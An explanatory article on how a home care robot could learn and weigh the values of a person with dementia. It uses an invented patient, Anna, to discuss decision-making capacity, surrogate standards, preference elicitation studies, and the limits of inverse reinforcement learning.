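# How a care robot can learn the values of a person with impaired cognition, and whose values it should follow

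## What the robot has to find out and why impaired cognition makes it hard

A care robot gives a dependent person physical or social help, such as reminding, fetching, guiding, monitoring or talking. Many potential users have dementia, a syndrome that erodes memory, communication and the ability to manage daily life. About 55 million people live with it worldwide, and *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots* (Kropf, 2025) cites estimates that the number will more than double by 2050. To help such a person well, a robot has to work out what they want and care about from words and behaviour that the illness distorts. It also needs a rule for cases where the person's present wishes, their earlier convictions, and the views of their family and carers conflict.

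Anna, an invented example, is 82 and has moderate Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia. She lives at home with a robot that reminds her of meals and medicines, fetches things, guides her to the shower and can alert other people. Her daughter holds power of attorney, the legal authority to make certain decisions on her behalf. Anna was modest, fastidious and vegetarian all her life, but she now refuses most evening showers and asks for ham.

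What Anna values is a question of fact, even if the facts are hard to establish. Those facts may not settle whose judgement decides when the evidence or the people disagree, because that is a question of authority. Suppose everyone knew that Anna believed for sixty years that eating animals was wrong, that she has lost that belief, and that ham now gives her real pleasure. Her daughter and a paid carer could both accept all of this, and the daughter might still refuse to buy ham while the carer made Anna a ham sandwich. Conversely, everyone may agree that the daughter decides about washing, yet she may have no idea why her mother will not wash.

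### What care robots do in 2026

Most care robots that people live with today talk to them, remind them to do things and watch them. Hyodol, a soft South Korean doll, reminds its owner to eat and take medicine, and uses ChatGPT to hold conversations. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use in the country, according to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026).

*The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a robot closer to Anna's. Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old man with a brain injury and dementia, lives with a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 in an apartment in Durham, New Hampshire. The robot, which a University of New Hampshire laboratory operates, rolls out several times a day to prompt exercise, lunch, water and medicine, and its gripper can hold out a water bottle. It starts its washing prompts only once Marquis has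 walked into the bathroom. The university's pilot studies cover five families for about six months each. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) reports that the robots start a routine at a set time or when sensors register an activity or a location. In one home, the robot's job was to suggest a walk when the temperature rose above 65 degrees Fahrenheit.

Care robots have severe physical limits. Kropf notes that social robots such as Pepper and Care-O-bot cannot lift people, take over their washing or support them as they walk, and that most cannot dress anyone. Bathing machines work alongside staff. Chen (2026) reports in *Wie Roboter den Alltag älterer Menschen verändern* that a mobile shower system in a care home in Wuzhen, China, has cut the staff needed to bathe a bedridden resident from two to one. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) describes humanoid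 robots that help with dressing and changing posture, which were presented as research at a forum in October 2026. O'Brien writes that humanoids are still far from useful in most homes and that one could injure a frail person if it tripped.

Anna's robot, then, can take her only as far as the bathroom door, so it cannot wash her against her will. It can still repeat the prompt until she gives in, choose more persuasive wording, or tell her daughter.

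### Following a plan and choosing between options

Marquis's robot carries out a care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall. People worked out beforehand what should happen and when, so the protocol already contains their judgement about what is good for him. To follow it, the robot needs sensors and a clock, but no model of what he values. A similar plan for Anna might have the robot repeat the shower prompt once after ten minutes and then message her daughter.

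But a robot that chooses for itself needs an estimate of what matters to Anna. When she says no at seven in the evening, it could ask again, wait until morning, bring a warm flannel, call the daughter or drop the matter. To rank those options, it has to compare how good each would be for her. It needs the same kind of estimate to decide how to remind her. A participant in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026) wanted the robot to "know if the person likes being told or asked".

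Designers can easily cross the line between the two kinds of robot without noticing. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed a Pepper robot to help people take their medicine. It begins with a spoken reminder, adds gestures if that fails, and finally leads the person to the pill bottle and talks them through each step. A language model runs the dialogue, with instructions that list reluctance and distraction as edge cases and direct it to keep the person motivated until the task is done. That may be defensible for prescribed tablets, but it means the designers decided that reluctance was an obstacle before any user had been reluctant. If the same design ran Anna's evening routine, the robot would treat her refusal as a motivation problem. The designers tested the system on healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, so the trial could not show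 what reluctance means in someone with dementia.

Kropf argues that care robots can act more objectively than human carers because they have no arbitrary goals of their own and keep to their programming. This is a fair description of a robot that follows a written protocol, but the argument is weaker when a language model chooses the robot's next action, because nobody has written down how the model ranks the options.

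### What Anna can decide, and when

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information for one particular decision and to communicate a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives a closely related list for medical decisions: choice, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation here means that the person believes the facts apply to them. Anna might be able to repeat that unwashed skin can become sore but not believe that she has gone a week without washing.

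Capacity depends on the decision and can change over time. Anna can probably choose between soup and a sandwich, but she may be unable to weigh up a move into a care home. In a lecture on advance directives, the law professor Pope (2023) points out that a patient may have capacity in the morning and not in the afternoon, and recommends helping people to reach their own decision before anyone decides for them. A fixed "lacks capacity" setting in the robot would therefore be wrong about Anna for much of the day. She refuses showers in the evening, when she may be least able to follow what the robot is proposing.

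Someone who wrongly judges that Anna has capacity fails to protect her, and someone who wrongly judges that she lacks it takes away her power to direct her own life. Even if she is found to lack capacity, what she wants still matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capacity gives two reasons for this. A person's well-being depends heavily on what they care about, and forced treatment can fail because the person doesn't cooperate, or can destroy trust that carers will need later. For example, if the robot nags Anna into a shower, she may refuse to take her tablets from it the next day.

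### Tastes, wishes and values

A taste is a liking for some sensation, such as the saltiness of ham. A wish is a want for something in particular, often at a particular moment, as when Anna wants to stay in her chair now. A value is a standard that a person considers right or important, such as honesty, modesty or not eating animals. One way to tell a value from a taste or a wish is by how the person sees a lapse. Someone who stops liking olives doesn't think they have done anything wrong, but a vegetarian who finds out that their soup contained bacon may feel that they have done wrong or been wronged.

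Anna's request for ham could belong to any of these kinds. She may have acquired a taste for salt, or she may want a sandwich like the one on the television. She may also still believe that eating animals is wrong but have lost track of what ham is, in which case she would reject it if she understood what it was. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska drew attention to this last possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that people with Alzheimer's disease can remain able to value something after losing the ability to act on that value. A patient may still believe that helping others is good, for example, but be too confused to work out how to help anyone.

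Anna's refusal to shower is harder to interpret because two of her lifelong values conflict. She is fastidious, so refusing to wash seems to abandon her standards, but she is also modest, and refusing to undress near somebody else is consistent with that. Felber, Pageau and colleagues (2021), in *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use*, observe that people normally wash alone to preserve their dignity. They infer that help from a robot may feel less intrusive than help from a person, since a robot is a tool. This is an argument rather than a finding, and a survey described by The Korea Daily gives it only partial support. Of 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community, 32.7% wanted a machine to check on their safety in the bathroom, and 31.7% worried about robots touching their bodies. Neither figure shows whether Anna's modesty would lead her to accept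 the robot at the bathroom door or refuse it.

### What the robot should estimate

In value learning, a machine infers what a person wants or values from their words, choices and reactions. The term is also used for some systems that learn only a person's tastes. A value-learning machine usually estimates a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person. For Anna, a robot might give a shower under protest tonight a 2, a warm flannel a 5 and a shower tomorrow morning a 7, and then choose the highest. These numbers should reflect only what is good for Anna, but it is easy to let her daughter's peace of mind or the carer's timetable influence them.

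What counts as good can be judged by the person's stated or considered preferences. A stated preference is what the person says or signals they want now. A considered preference is what they would want, or did want, after informed reflection guided by their own values. Anna's request for ham is a stated preference, while her vegetarian diet, if she thought it through, expressed a considered one.

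A person's later view can be more considered than their earlier one. Sanborn reports that one man in the New Hampshire pilots asked for a daily reminder to put on suitable shoes for his walk, but later found the reminder intrusive because he already knew that he could manage. His later view was arguably better informed because, unlike his first, it was based on experience of the robot.

Surrogates, usually relatives or appointed attorneys, decide for people without capacity and have long faced the same problem. Medical ethics offers them two standards. Under substituted judgement, the surrogate decides as the person would have decided if they had capacity. Under best interests, the surrogate decides for the person's overall good, with their wishes as one consideration.

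To apply substituted judgement, Anna's daughter would have to imagine what her mother would decide about the ham if she had a clear mind and full knowledge of her present state. Her mother would probably refuse it, though the earlier Anna might have said that once she reached this state, people should give her whatever she enjoys. To apply best interests, the daughter would weigh the pleasure of the sandwich against her mother's health and lifelong wishes, and might well allow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on substitute decisions notes that surrogates have mostly used best interests when they knew little about the patient, and so relied on what a reasonable person would want. The standard doesn't require this, and a best-interests judgement can be as specific to Anna as any other.

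An engineer has to choose a standard before the robot starts learning, because each standard requires different evidence. To support substituted judgement, the robot needs to know how Anna used to reason, which her behaviour this month reveals little about. To support best interests, it needs to know, among other things, what comforts and distresses her now. Philosophers disagree about which standard should take priority when a person's past convictions conflict with what she wants now, so an engineer who chooses a training target takes a side.

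### Why ordinary personalisation misreads Anna

Ordinary personalisation systems, such as film recommenders, treat each choice as evidence of a preference. If a viewer keeps skipping war films, the system offers fewer of them. This works fairly well because viewers know what they are skipping and can search for a war film when they want one. Anna may not understand what she is refusing, or be able to ask for it later. Her "no" to a shower could have several explanations, each calling for different help.

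| What may lie behind the refusal | What it would show about her values | Help that would suit |
|---|---|---|
| The bathroom is cold, or she is tired | She still cares about being clean | A warmer room or a morning shower |
| She believes she has already washed | She still cares about being clean | A towel and fresh clothes in view as a cue |
| She does not want to undress near anyone | Her modesty is intact | Privacy, with the robot outside the door |
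| She is afraid of falling | She wants to feel safe | A shower seat and a handrail |
| Being clean no longer matters to her | One of her values has faded | Fewer showers and a regular check of her skin |

In an invented example, the robot only counts how often Anna accepts a shower. It proposes one on 30 evenings and she accepts 6 times, so it puts her liking for showers at 20% and begins to offer them less often. But the bathroom was warm on 6 of those evenings and cold on 24. She accepted on 5 of the warm evenings (83%) and 1 of the cold ones (4%), so the 20% mostly reflected the bathroom's temperature. A person without dementia would have complained about the cold or turned up the radiator. Anna may not connect her discomfort with the temperature, or may not find the words for it.

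Real deployments have the same weakness. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) placed a robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation, a therapy of themed activities and conversation. The participants completed nearly half of the sessions, and relatives often helped to start them. If a program had taken each completed session as a sign of enjoyment, it would partly have been recording whether a relative was at home. The record itself can also be wrong. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) describes a prototype whose speech recognition frequently failed to understand the five people with dementia who tested it. A robot with that fault may log a refusal when Anna has not refused.

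Errors of this sort also reinforce themselves. Once the robot offers fewer showers, Anna has fewer chances to accept one, so its low estimate goes uncorrected. Similarly, if ham becomes the default lunch, she eats what she is served, and the robot treats each meal as further evidence that she prefers ham.

Moral values pose a deeper problem than noise, because how often a person makes a choice is a poor guide to her convictions. Anna's refusal of the roast at her own wedding would be better evidence of hers than two hundred lunches, but a robot that arrived after her diagnosis has seen only the lunches and other choices she made while ill. It would be just as wrong to dismiss those choices as symptoms. A robot that discounted everything new about Anna could not learn that she has come to like strawberries, or that she would now rather have a bath.

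## Asking the person and those who know them

The most direct way to find out why Anna refuses her evening shower is to ask her, ideally while she can still explain herself. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) gives two reasons for preferring what a person has deliberately said to what others infer about them. A statement is direct evidence of a preference the person formed, while an inference is an estimate of what they would probably prefer. A deliberate statement is also an act of choice, so following it respects the person's decision. The paper is about medical treatment, where relatives misjudge the patient's preference in about a third of cases. Direct evidence is just as useful for showers and meals, but a mumbled "no" at seven in the evening may not be a deliberate choice.

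### Questions Anna can manage

According to HIGN's nursing guide *Decision Making in Older Adults with Dementia*, poor recall may hide the ability of someone with mild to moderate dementia to make a decision. To answer a question with four options, Anna has to remember them as well as choose one. The robot can rely less on her memory by asking one short question at a time and keeping two options in view, such as a bath towel and a flannel.

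Pictures can help too. The Preferences for Everyday Living Inventory (PELI) is a questionnaire that asks older people how important everyday activities and arrangements are to them. *Variety of Identifying and Assessing Preferences of Everyday Living of Older Adults* (Roes and Van Haitsma, 2021) describes a version with photographs for people who have difficulty communicating. Older adults who reviewed the photographs commented on their quality and context, among other things. Anna might well respond differently to a photograph of a hotel bathroom than to one of her own bathroom.

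A two-option question such as "Would you like your shower now or at eight?" leaves Anna no way to refuse, so the robot should add "or not today". She may also forget the start of a question and repeat the last option. Suppose she answers "shower" eight times out of ten when the robot asks "bath or shower?", and "bath" eight times out of ten when it asks "shower or bath?". The robot has then learned nothing about how she likes to wash.

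Open questions avoid suggesting answers to Anna. Köhler, Görß and colleagues (2022), in *Matching values to technology*, asked ten people with cognitive impairment what their everyday life looked like and what they liked to do. Participants scored between 15 and 29 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, orientation and language on which lower scores mean greater impairment. The interviews averaged about 25 minutes, and the one with the lowest-scoring participant lasted 32. The researchers then inferred the participants' values from the transcripts. A robot that did this for Anna would have to keep what she said separate from its interpretation.

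The time of asking also matters. In *Testing the EQ-HWB-9 with seven-day versus today recall periods in dementia*, the carers of 74 people with dementia kept a two-week diary and noted a fluctuation in health in 41% of their daily entries. Well-being scores varied more for people whose health fluctuated more. One carer interviewed for *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking* described a man who was fine on a morning walk but became exhausted on shopping trips. Both studies concern well-being rather than preferences, but they give good reason to choose the morning, when Anna can follow the question, to ask her about washing. Her morning answer still can't replace an evening one, because she may sincerely say at ten in the morning that she likes showers and dread them at seven in the evening.

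### How steady the answers are

Interviewers asked 51 people with MMSE scores between 13 and 26 about their preferences and their part in daily decisions. They asked parallel questions within a week, and the answers were consistent. *Care Values in Dementia*, a later study of people with dementia and their relatives, cites this result among others as evidence that people in the early and middle stages can report their own values reliably.

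Agreement on single questions is less consistent. In *Preference Consistency* (2020), nursing home residents completed the PELI twice, five to seven days apart. Veterans in US Veterans Affairs homes gave exactly the same answer 56% of the time, and residents of other homes 66% of the time. By a looser standard of agreement, the figures were 88% and 95%. The sample was not limited to people with dementia.

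Exact agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often two unrelated answers would match. Suppose, for illustration, that residents call 70% of items very important, 20% somewhat important and 10% unimportant. Two answers drawn at random from that mix would match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time, so an observed match rate of 56% would be barely better than chance. A designer should make the same calculation with Anna's own answers before relying on them. The robot should also ask her several times about anything that matters to her.

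Over longer periods, average ratings barely change. Wilkins, Locascio and colleagues, in *Potential impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on everyday preferences*, followed 27 people with cognitive impairment for about three years. On a four-point scale where 1 means very important, their average rating for social engagement was 1.90 in the first two rounds and 1.89 in the third. During the pandemic they rated making their own choices as more important than before, which suggests that answers can reflect a real change in circumstances. However, an average can stay steady while individual ratings move in opposite directions. The study also began with 116 people, and those who completed all three rounds had milder impairment at the start than those who didn't. Anna, whose dementia is moderate, is more like the people who dropped out.

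Another test of consistency is whether answers to related questions are correlated. Whitlatch, Feinberg and Tucke (2005), in *Measuring the Values and Preferences for Everyday Care*, checked this for a 24-item scale in a sample of 111. They used Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 0 when answers to related items are uncorrelated and approaches 1 when they are strongly correlated. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.82, so the participants were not answering at random.

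A person may keep giving the same answer about their values after it has lost its meaning for them. When 122 older people described their political orientation twice, six months apart, 84% gave the same answer, and cognitive status made no significant difference. But among those with cognitive impairment, the stated orientation matched their policy choices less well. Anna could similarly keep calling herself a vegetarian after she has stopped connecting the word with not eating ham.

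### Asking about moral values

Rating scales work badly for moral values because people rate nearly everything as important. In *Care Values in Dementia*, the pairs who largely agreed with each other gave four values average ratings from 2.52 to 2.73 out of 3. If Anna rates both cleanliness and modesty as very important, her ratings don't show which one the robot should put first at the bathroom door.

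Asking people to make trade-offs reveals more about what they value. *Evaluation of Patient and Care Partner Values when Considering Dementia Treatment Outcomes* asked 47 people with dementia and 154 family carers to divide 100 points among six possible benefits of treatment while thinking aloud. Anna may find the arithmetic too hard, but the robot could pose the same kind of choice in a short story: "Your hair needs washing, and the only person who can help is a man you don't know. Would you let him, or would you wait?"

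To find out whether Anna still objects to eating animals, the robot has to do more than ask whether she likes ham, which is a question about taste. It has to remind her what ham is and ask whether eating it is all right. It could also ask how she would feel if a friend told her, after she had eaten some soup, that it had bacon in it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing, described in *The problem of value change* (Sergeant 2024), explains why such questions help. It holds that to value something is to believe that it is valuable, to see it as a reason for acting and to have feelings about it that one considers appropriate. The robot can ask Anna about each of these.

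Sergeant also retells one of Jaworska's cases, about a patient who could not name the day of the week or find the bathroom. The patient wanted to volunteer for research because she believed she should "help her fellow man". The word "should" separates her answer from a passing wish. The ethicist Karin Jongsma doubts that people with dementia can usually value anything in the full sense, because values have to be developed and reflected on over time. Sergeant replies that valuing need not depend on long-term memory. Whoever is right, the robot would learn more from a reason like this than from a rating. Whether such a reason should outrank what Anna believed earlier is a separate question.

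Anna may give no reason because she has lost the words for it. She may also make up a reason to fill a gap in her memory, so the robot should ask again on another day, in different words, and note whether she gives the same one.

### Advance conversations

Anna could have answered these questions more fully before she became ill. In advance care planning, people work out and record the care they would want later. Van der Steen and colleagues worked with experts from 33 countries to define it for dementia as communication adapted to the person's capacity and continued with their family where possible.

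*PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that uses a language model for such conversations. An assistant interviews the user about their values, asking one question at a time and skipping any the user has already answered. The program scores each reply for relevance, appropriateness and content, and asks a follow-up question if the score is low. Another assistant answers medical questions using a database that doctors have checked. Before the user records a decision, a third assistant goes through its possible effects, including those on quality of life, cost and carers' workload.

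The follow-up questions address a problem that a social worker described to the designers. A patient said nothing during a consultation and chose every available treatment. The patient's family was shocked and kept asking questions afterwards. They discovered that the patient wanted to die with dignity, so the patient changed the decision.

Hsu and colleagues compared the website with and without its assistants in a study of twelve people aged 26 to 73. Users wrote an average of 358 words with the assistants and 88 without them, and eleven of the twelve preferred the version with assistants. Longer answers aren't necessarily truer. One user decided to refuse all treatments after learning that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds, and said they would otherwise probably have accepted them all. A considered preference requires this kind of informed reflection, but whoever selects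 the facts gains a great deal of influence.

Other users felt rushed or got stuck on the follow-up questions, and in a separate usability test one kept answering because skipping felt rude. Anna would probably find all of this harder, and the designers did not test PreCare on people with dementia. It is somewhat encouraging that 38 people with early-stage dementia in *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* completed a questionnaire about values and left very few answers blank. But people with dementia in *Aging in place preferences of older adults with cognitive impairment* often became uncomfortable thinking about future care. A robot that raises the subject should keep it brief and drop it if Anna becomes upset. It should also ask about personal care as well as medical treatment, since instructions about resuscitation don't cover who may help her undress.

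### What relatives and staff get wrong

Anna's daughter has known her for decades, but relatives tend to underestimate how much things matter to the person they care for. Medical Xpress' *Caregivers and their relatives disagree about care given, received* (2011) describes a study by Penn State and the Benjamin Rose Institute on Aging. Researchers interviewed 266 pairs, each made up of a carer and a relative with mild to moderate dementia, about autonomy, control, family, safety and being a burden. On average, carers underestimated how important all five were to their relatives.

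The 228 pairs in *Care Values in Dementia* came closer to agreement. On the three-point scale, relatives' ratings averaged 0.15 lower than the person's own for avoiding being a burden and for choosing who helps, and 0.11 lower for social activities. For autonomy, the averages were almost the same. But overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an average, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.38 for autonomy and 0.11 for choosing who helps, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A daughter's rating would therefore be a very poor guide to how much Anna minds who helps her wash.

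The errors were concentrated in about a quarter of the pairs, whose relatives underrated the wish not to be a burden by 0.57 points. Strained relationships were more common in this group, and so were confirmed diagnoses of dementia, even after the researchers allowed for the person's test score. The diagnosis itself may lead relatives to expect less of the person. The gaps can be wider in hospital. *Incongruent perceptions of the care values of hospitalized persons with dementia*, a pilot study of 42 pairs, found differences of 0.33 for autonomy and 0.49 for being a burden. Wilkins and colleagues found that partners undervalued social contact more as impairment increased, so those who speak for the person may become less accurate as the person loses speech.

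A gap between two ratings doesn't prove that the relative is wrong. Anna might call everything very important, or her daughter might be describing convictions that her mother no longer expresses. But carers also have their own priorities. In the points exercise, they gave reducing agitation more weight than people with dementia did, and a carer worn out by agitation could easily assume that the person also wants it reduced. Carers also use different baselines. When asked whether someone's state had varied during the week, some looked only for departures from the person's "new normal". If Anna's daughter says that her mother is "fine about washing", the robot needs to ask whether she means compared with last month or with ten years ago.

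There is less evidence on professional carers. *Elicitation of quantitative, choice-based preferences for Person-Centered Care* describes a plan to compare physicians' judgements with the choices of people with dementia, but physicians would not be the ones helping Anna in the bathroom. Carers' experience in an institution may also be less useful in her home. Bergmann, Stacke and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a Preference Tool in Different Care Settings in Germany*, found that body care mattered to people in nursing homes, while social contact and food were also important to people receiving care at home.

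A small trial, listed to start in April 2026, is designed to reduce these errors. According to BiotechHunter's *An Intervention to Reduce Discrepancy in Everyday Preferences*, the person and their partner will each complete the PELI separately before a clinician helps them align their answers. Anna's robot could also question her daughter and her carer separately, so that neither adopts the other's view. Asking what they have seen Anna do would be better than asking how important they think modesty is to her.

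### When Anna can no longer explain

When a person can no longer speak, their behaviour becomes a more important source of evidence. Anna's smile as she eats a ham sandwich shows that she is enjoying it, but she may still believe that eating animals is wrong. If her shoulders drop under a warm flannel, she is probably comfortable, though she may only be sleepy or have given up objecting. Software that interprets facial expressions introduces further errors.

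Resistance is good evidence that Anna doesn't want what is happening now, but it doesn't show why. Her carers can narrow the possibilities by changing one thing at a time. If she still pushes them away in a warm bathroom but relaxes when they wait outside, modesty is a more likely explanation than cold. One evening proves little, so they would need to see the pattern repeat.

Seeking out an activity can come closer to showing that a person values it. Sergeant argues that someone with advanced dementia who regularly seeks out an activity, such as talking with loved ones, can count as valuing it. But the behavior could also be habit. Anna might walk to the kitchen at noon every day without caring much about lunch.

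Agitation is especially hard to interpret. Veeva's trial listing *Enhancing everyday autonomy for people with dementia* reports that mismatches between a person's everyday preferences and their carer's estimates are associated with more behavioural and psychological symptoms. The researchers suspect that misread preferences leave needs unmet, which causes the symptoms. If so, Anna's agitation at seven may be a protest against the shower. But agitation could also strain the relationship and make carers worse judges of the person's preferences, and Köhler and colleagues note that disorientation and confusion can cause difficult behaviour too. The robot should therefore record what it observed, such as "pushed the flannel away", rather than an interpretation, such as "dislikes washing".

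### The record Anna's robot should hold

This evidence is useful later only if the robot records each piece with its source, its date, Anna's state at the time and any reason she gave. The example entries below are invented.

| Date and source | What Anna said or did | Her state | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968, as her sister recalled in May 2026 | Refused the roast at her own wedding | Well | "It's wrong to kill them," as her sister remembers it |
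| 3 October 2026, 10 a.m., Anna to the robot | Chose a flannel over a shower, whichever came first in the question | Rested, followed the question | "I don't like people looking at me" |
| 5 October 2026, 7 p.m., robot's observation | Said no and gripped the door frame | Tired, thought it was morning | None |
| 6 October 2026, 12.30 p.m., paid carer | Asked for ham and smiled as she ate it | Calm, but nobody asked what she thought ham was | "It's nice and salty" |

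The wedding entry has two dates because a memory can change in 58 years, and the robot should not treat the sister's account as if it had heard Anna herself. When Anna gives no reason, the robot leaves the last column empty. If her carer thinks she gripped the door frame because she was afraid of falling, the robot can store that as a separate entry under the carer's name. If it put the carer's guess in the empty column, Anna's daughter might later read it as Anna's own explanation.

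## Inferring values from behaviour when choices are unreliable

Most of the evidence Anna's robot gets will be her behaviour, because she accepts and refuses things all day but can explain herself only some of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning is the standard method for inferring what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how good each outcome is, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and looks for the reward that would best explain their actions. A robot that did this for Anna would treat the reward it inferred as her utility.

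The method depends on an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. If the robot assumed that people always choose what is best for them, one refused shower would prove that Anna was better off without it. Researchers usually assume that people tend to choose the better option but make random mistakes. For a yes-or-no offer, the probability that the person accepts is then

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βu))

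where u is how much better accepting would be for the person than refusing, and β is choice reliability. When β is 0, Anna accepts half of all offers, however good or bad they are. If a shower has a utility of +1, she accepts it 55% of the time when β is 0.2 and 88% of the time when β is 2. With a very large β she almost never makes a mistake.

### Ten offers of a shower

Suppose the robot is trying to learn whether Anna values washing. For simplicity, it considers only two possibilities, u = +1 (she does) and u = −1 (she doesn't), and starts with even odds. After each offer, it uses Bayes' rule to update the odds that she values washing, multiplying them by the probability of her response if she does, divided by its probability if she doesn't. With β = 2, she accepts with probability 0.88 if she values washing and 0.12 if she doesn't, so an acceptance multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and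 a refusal divides them by the same factor. The general factor is e^β, so with β = 0.2 each response shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.2.

In a made-up example, the robot offers Anna five morning showers and five evening showers, and she accepts four in the morning and one in the evening. If β is 2 for every offer, her five acceptances and five refusals cancel out and the odds stay at 1:1.

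*Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021), a paper on personalised robots in dementia care, notes that many people with dementia experience "sundowning", an increase in confusion, anxiety and agitation late in the day. If a designer lowers β to 0.2 for the evenings for this reason, Anna's refusals at that time count for very little.

| Evening β | Morning evidence | Evening evidence | Odds that Anna values washing |
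|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 403:1 in favour | 403:1 against | 1:1 |
| 0.2 | 403:1 in favour | 1.82:1 against | 221:1 |

Anna did the same things in both rows, so the estimate moved from even odds to near certainty only because a designer changed one setting.

### Confusion or dislike

Anna may be clear-headed at seven in the evening and simply dislike washing then, perhaps because she is tired and comfortable in her chair. In the model, an evening shower then has u = −1 and β stays at 2, and the probability that she accepts exactly one evening shower in five is 36%. If she values evening showers but is confused, with u = +1 and β = 0.2, the probability is 11%. The evening record is thus about three times as likely if she dislikes evening showers as if she is confused. A designer who initially thought confusion three times as likely as dislike would now think the two about equally likely.

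If Anna's confusion is random, more data can help the robot learn whether she likes evening showers. A record of 4 acceptances in 20 offers would be about 100 times more likely if she disliked them than if she liked them. Random confusion can move her acceptance rate towards one half, but it can't lower the rate of someone who likes showers to one fifth.

However, confusion in dementia is often not random. Suppose Anna likes to be clean but believes, on about nine evenings in ten, that she has already showered. On those evenings she turns down a second shower that seems pointless to her, and overall she accepts about 20% of offers. She would also accept 20% if she instead disliked evening showers and had a β of about 1.4. Both explanations predict the same acceptance rate, so the robot could count acceptances for ten years without finding out which was true.

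The ambiguity may do little harm when choosing a time, since a morning shower makes sense under both explanations. It matters more if Anna's carer can only come in the evening. A dry towel and a gentle reminder could help her do something she wants to do if she wrongly believes that she has washed, but the reminder would be pestering if she dislikes evening showers.

### Why more observation may not help

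Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this is a general problem. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and watching for longer doesn't solve the problem. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function, because for each one there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour.

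Three of the combinations that fit Anna's behaviour are absurd:

- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants nothing, and her behaviour is a fixed routine.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and fails every time.

When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate an explanation. By this measure, the three absurd explanations are among the simplest available. A sensible account of Anna, in which she likes to be clean, loses track of the day and hates the cold, takes a longer program because it has to specify each of her weaknesses and how strong it is. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any sensible account produces another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite.

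Assuming a reasonable programming language, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, and they also prove the claim about the reversal. Their claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments, such as the number of details that any account of human bias has to specify.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out what others want all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have derived these assumptions from behaviour alone. They hope that a machine could infer values from a few minimal assumptions and enough data. For Anna, a designer might assume that she dislikes being cold and would not want a shower if she had just had one.

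The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on learning from behaviour, since every carer also relies on assumptions to understand Anna. But somebody has to supply the robot's assumptions, and people are least likely to share them when interpreting the behaviour of someone with dementia. Two experienced carers who agree about why a healthy person refuses a shower may disagree about whether Anna's refusal is a symptom. Assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

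The choice model has a smaller version of the same problem. Since β and u appear only as a product, a person who cares a little and chooses reliably behaves just like one who cares a great deal and chooses erratically. To weigh a shower against the distress it causes, the robot needs to know how much Anna cares, but it can't learn that from her acceptance rate alone.

### Mistaken beliefs and temptation

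*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that builds in some of the missing assumptions. A simulated person walks around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. From the route, the program infers what the person likes, which places they believe are open, and how easily they give in to temptation.

The program represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward d steps in the future by 1/(1 + kd). A larger k means a more impatient person. Rewards lose value quickly at first and more slowly later, so people can reverse their own plans. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

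In one scenario, the person walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A program that only counted choices would record a preference for doughnuts. The program by Evans and colleagues also tests the explanation that the person preferred the café but gave in when the doughnuts were close. In another scenario, the person ends up with doughnuts on two of three trips, but on the other avoids the doughnut shop by taking a longer route to the café. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café.

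The researchers then asked people to interpret the same walks. Of 50 participants who saw the three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. Other results were clearer. In one experiment, 120 participants rated possible explanations, and those about yielding to temptation or avoiding it scored highest. In another, 71 participants wrote their own explanations, and the three most common kinds were also the three the program ranked highest.

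These experiments compare the program with human judgement because a simulated diner's route has no independently correct interpretation. They show that the program makes the same assumptions that people ordinarily make. Relatives who rely on such assumptions often misjudge what a person with dementia cares about, so a program could match the judgement of Anna's daughter perfectly and repeat her mistakes.

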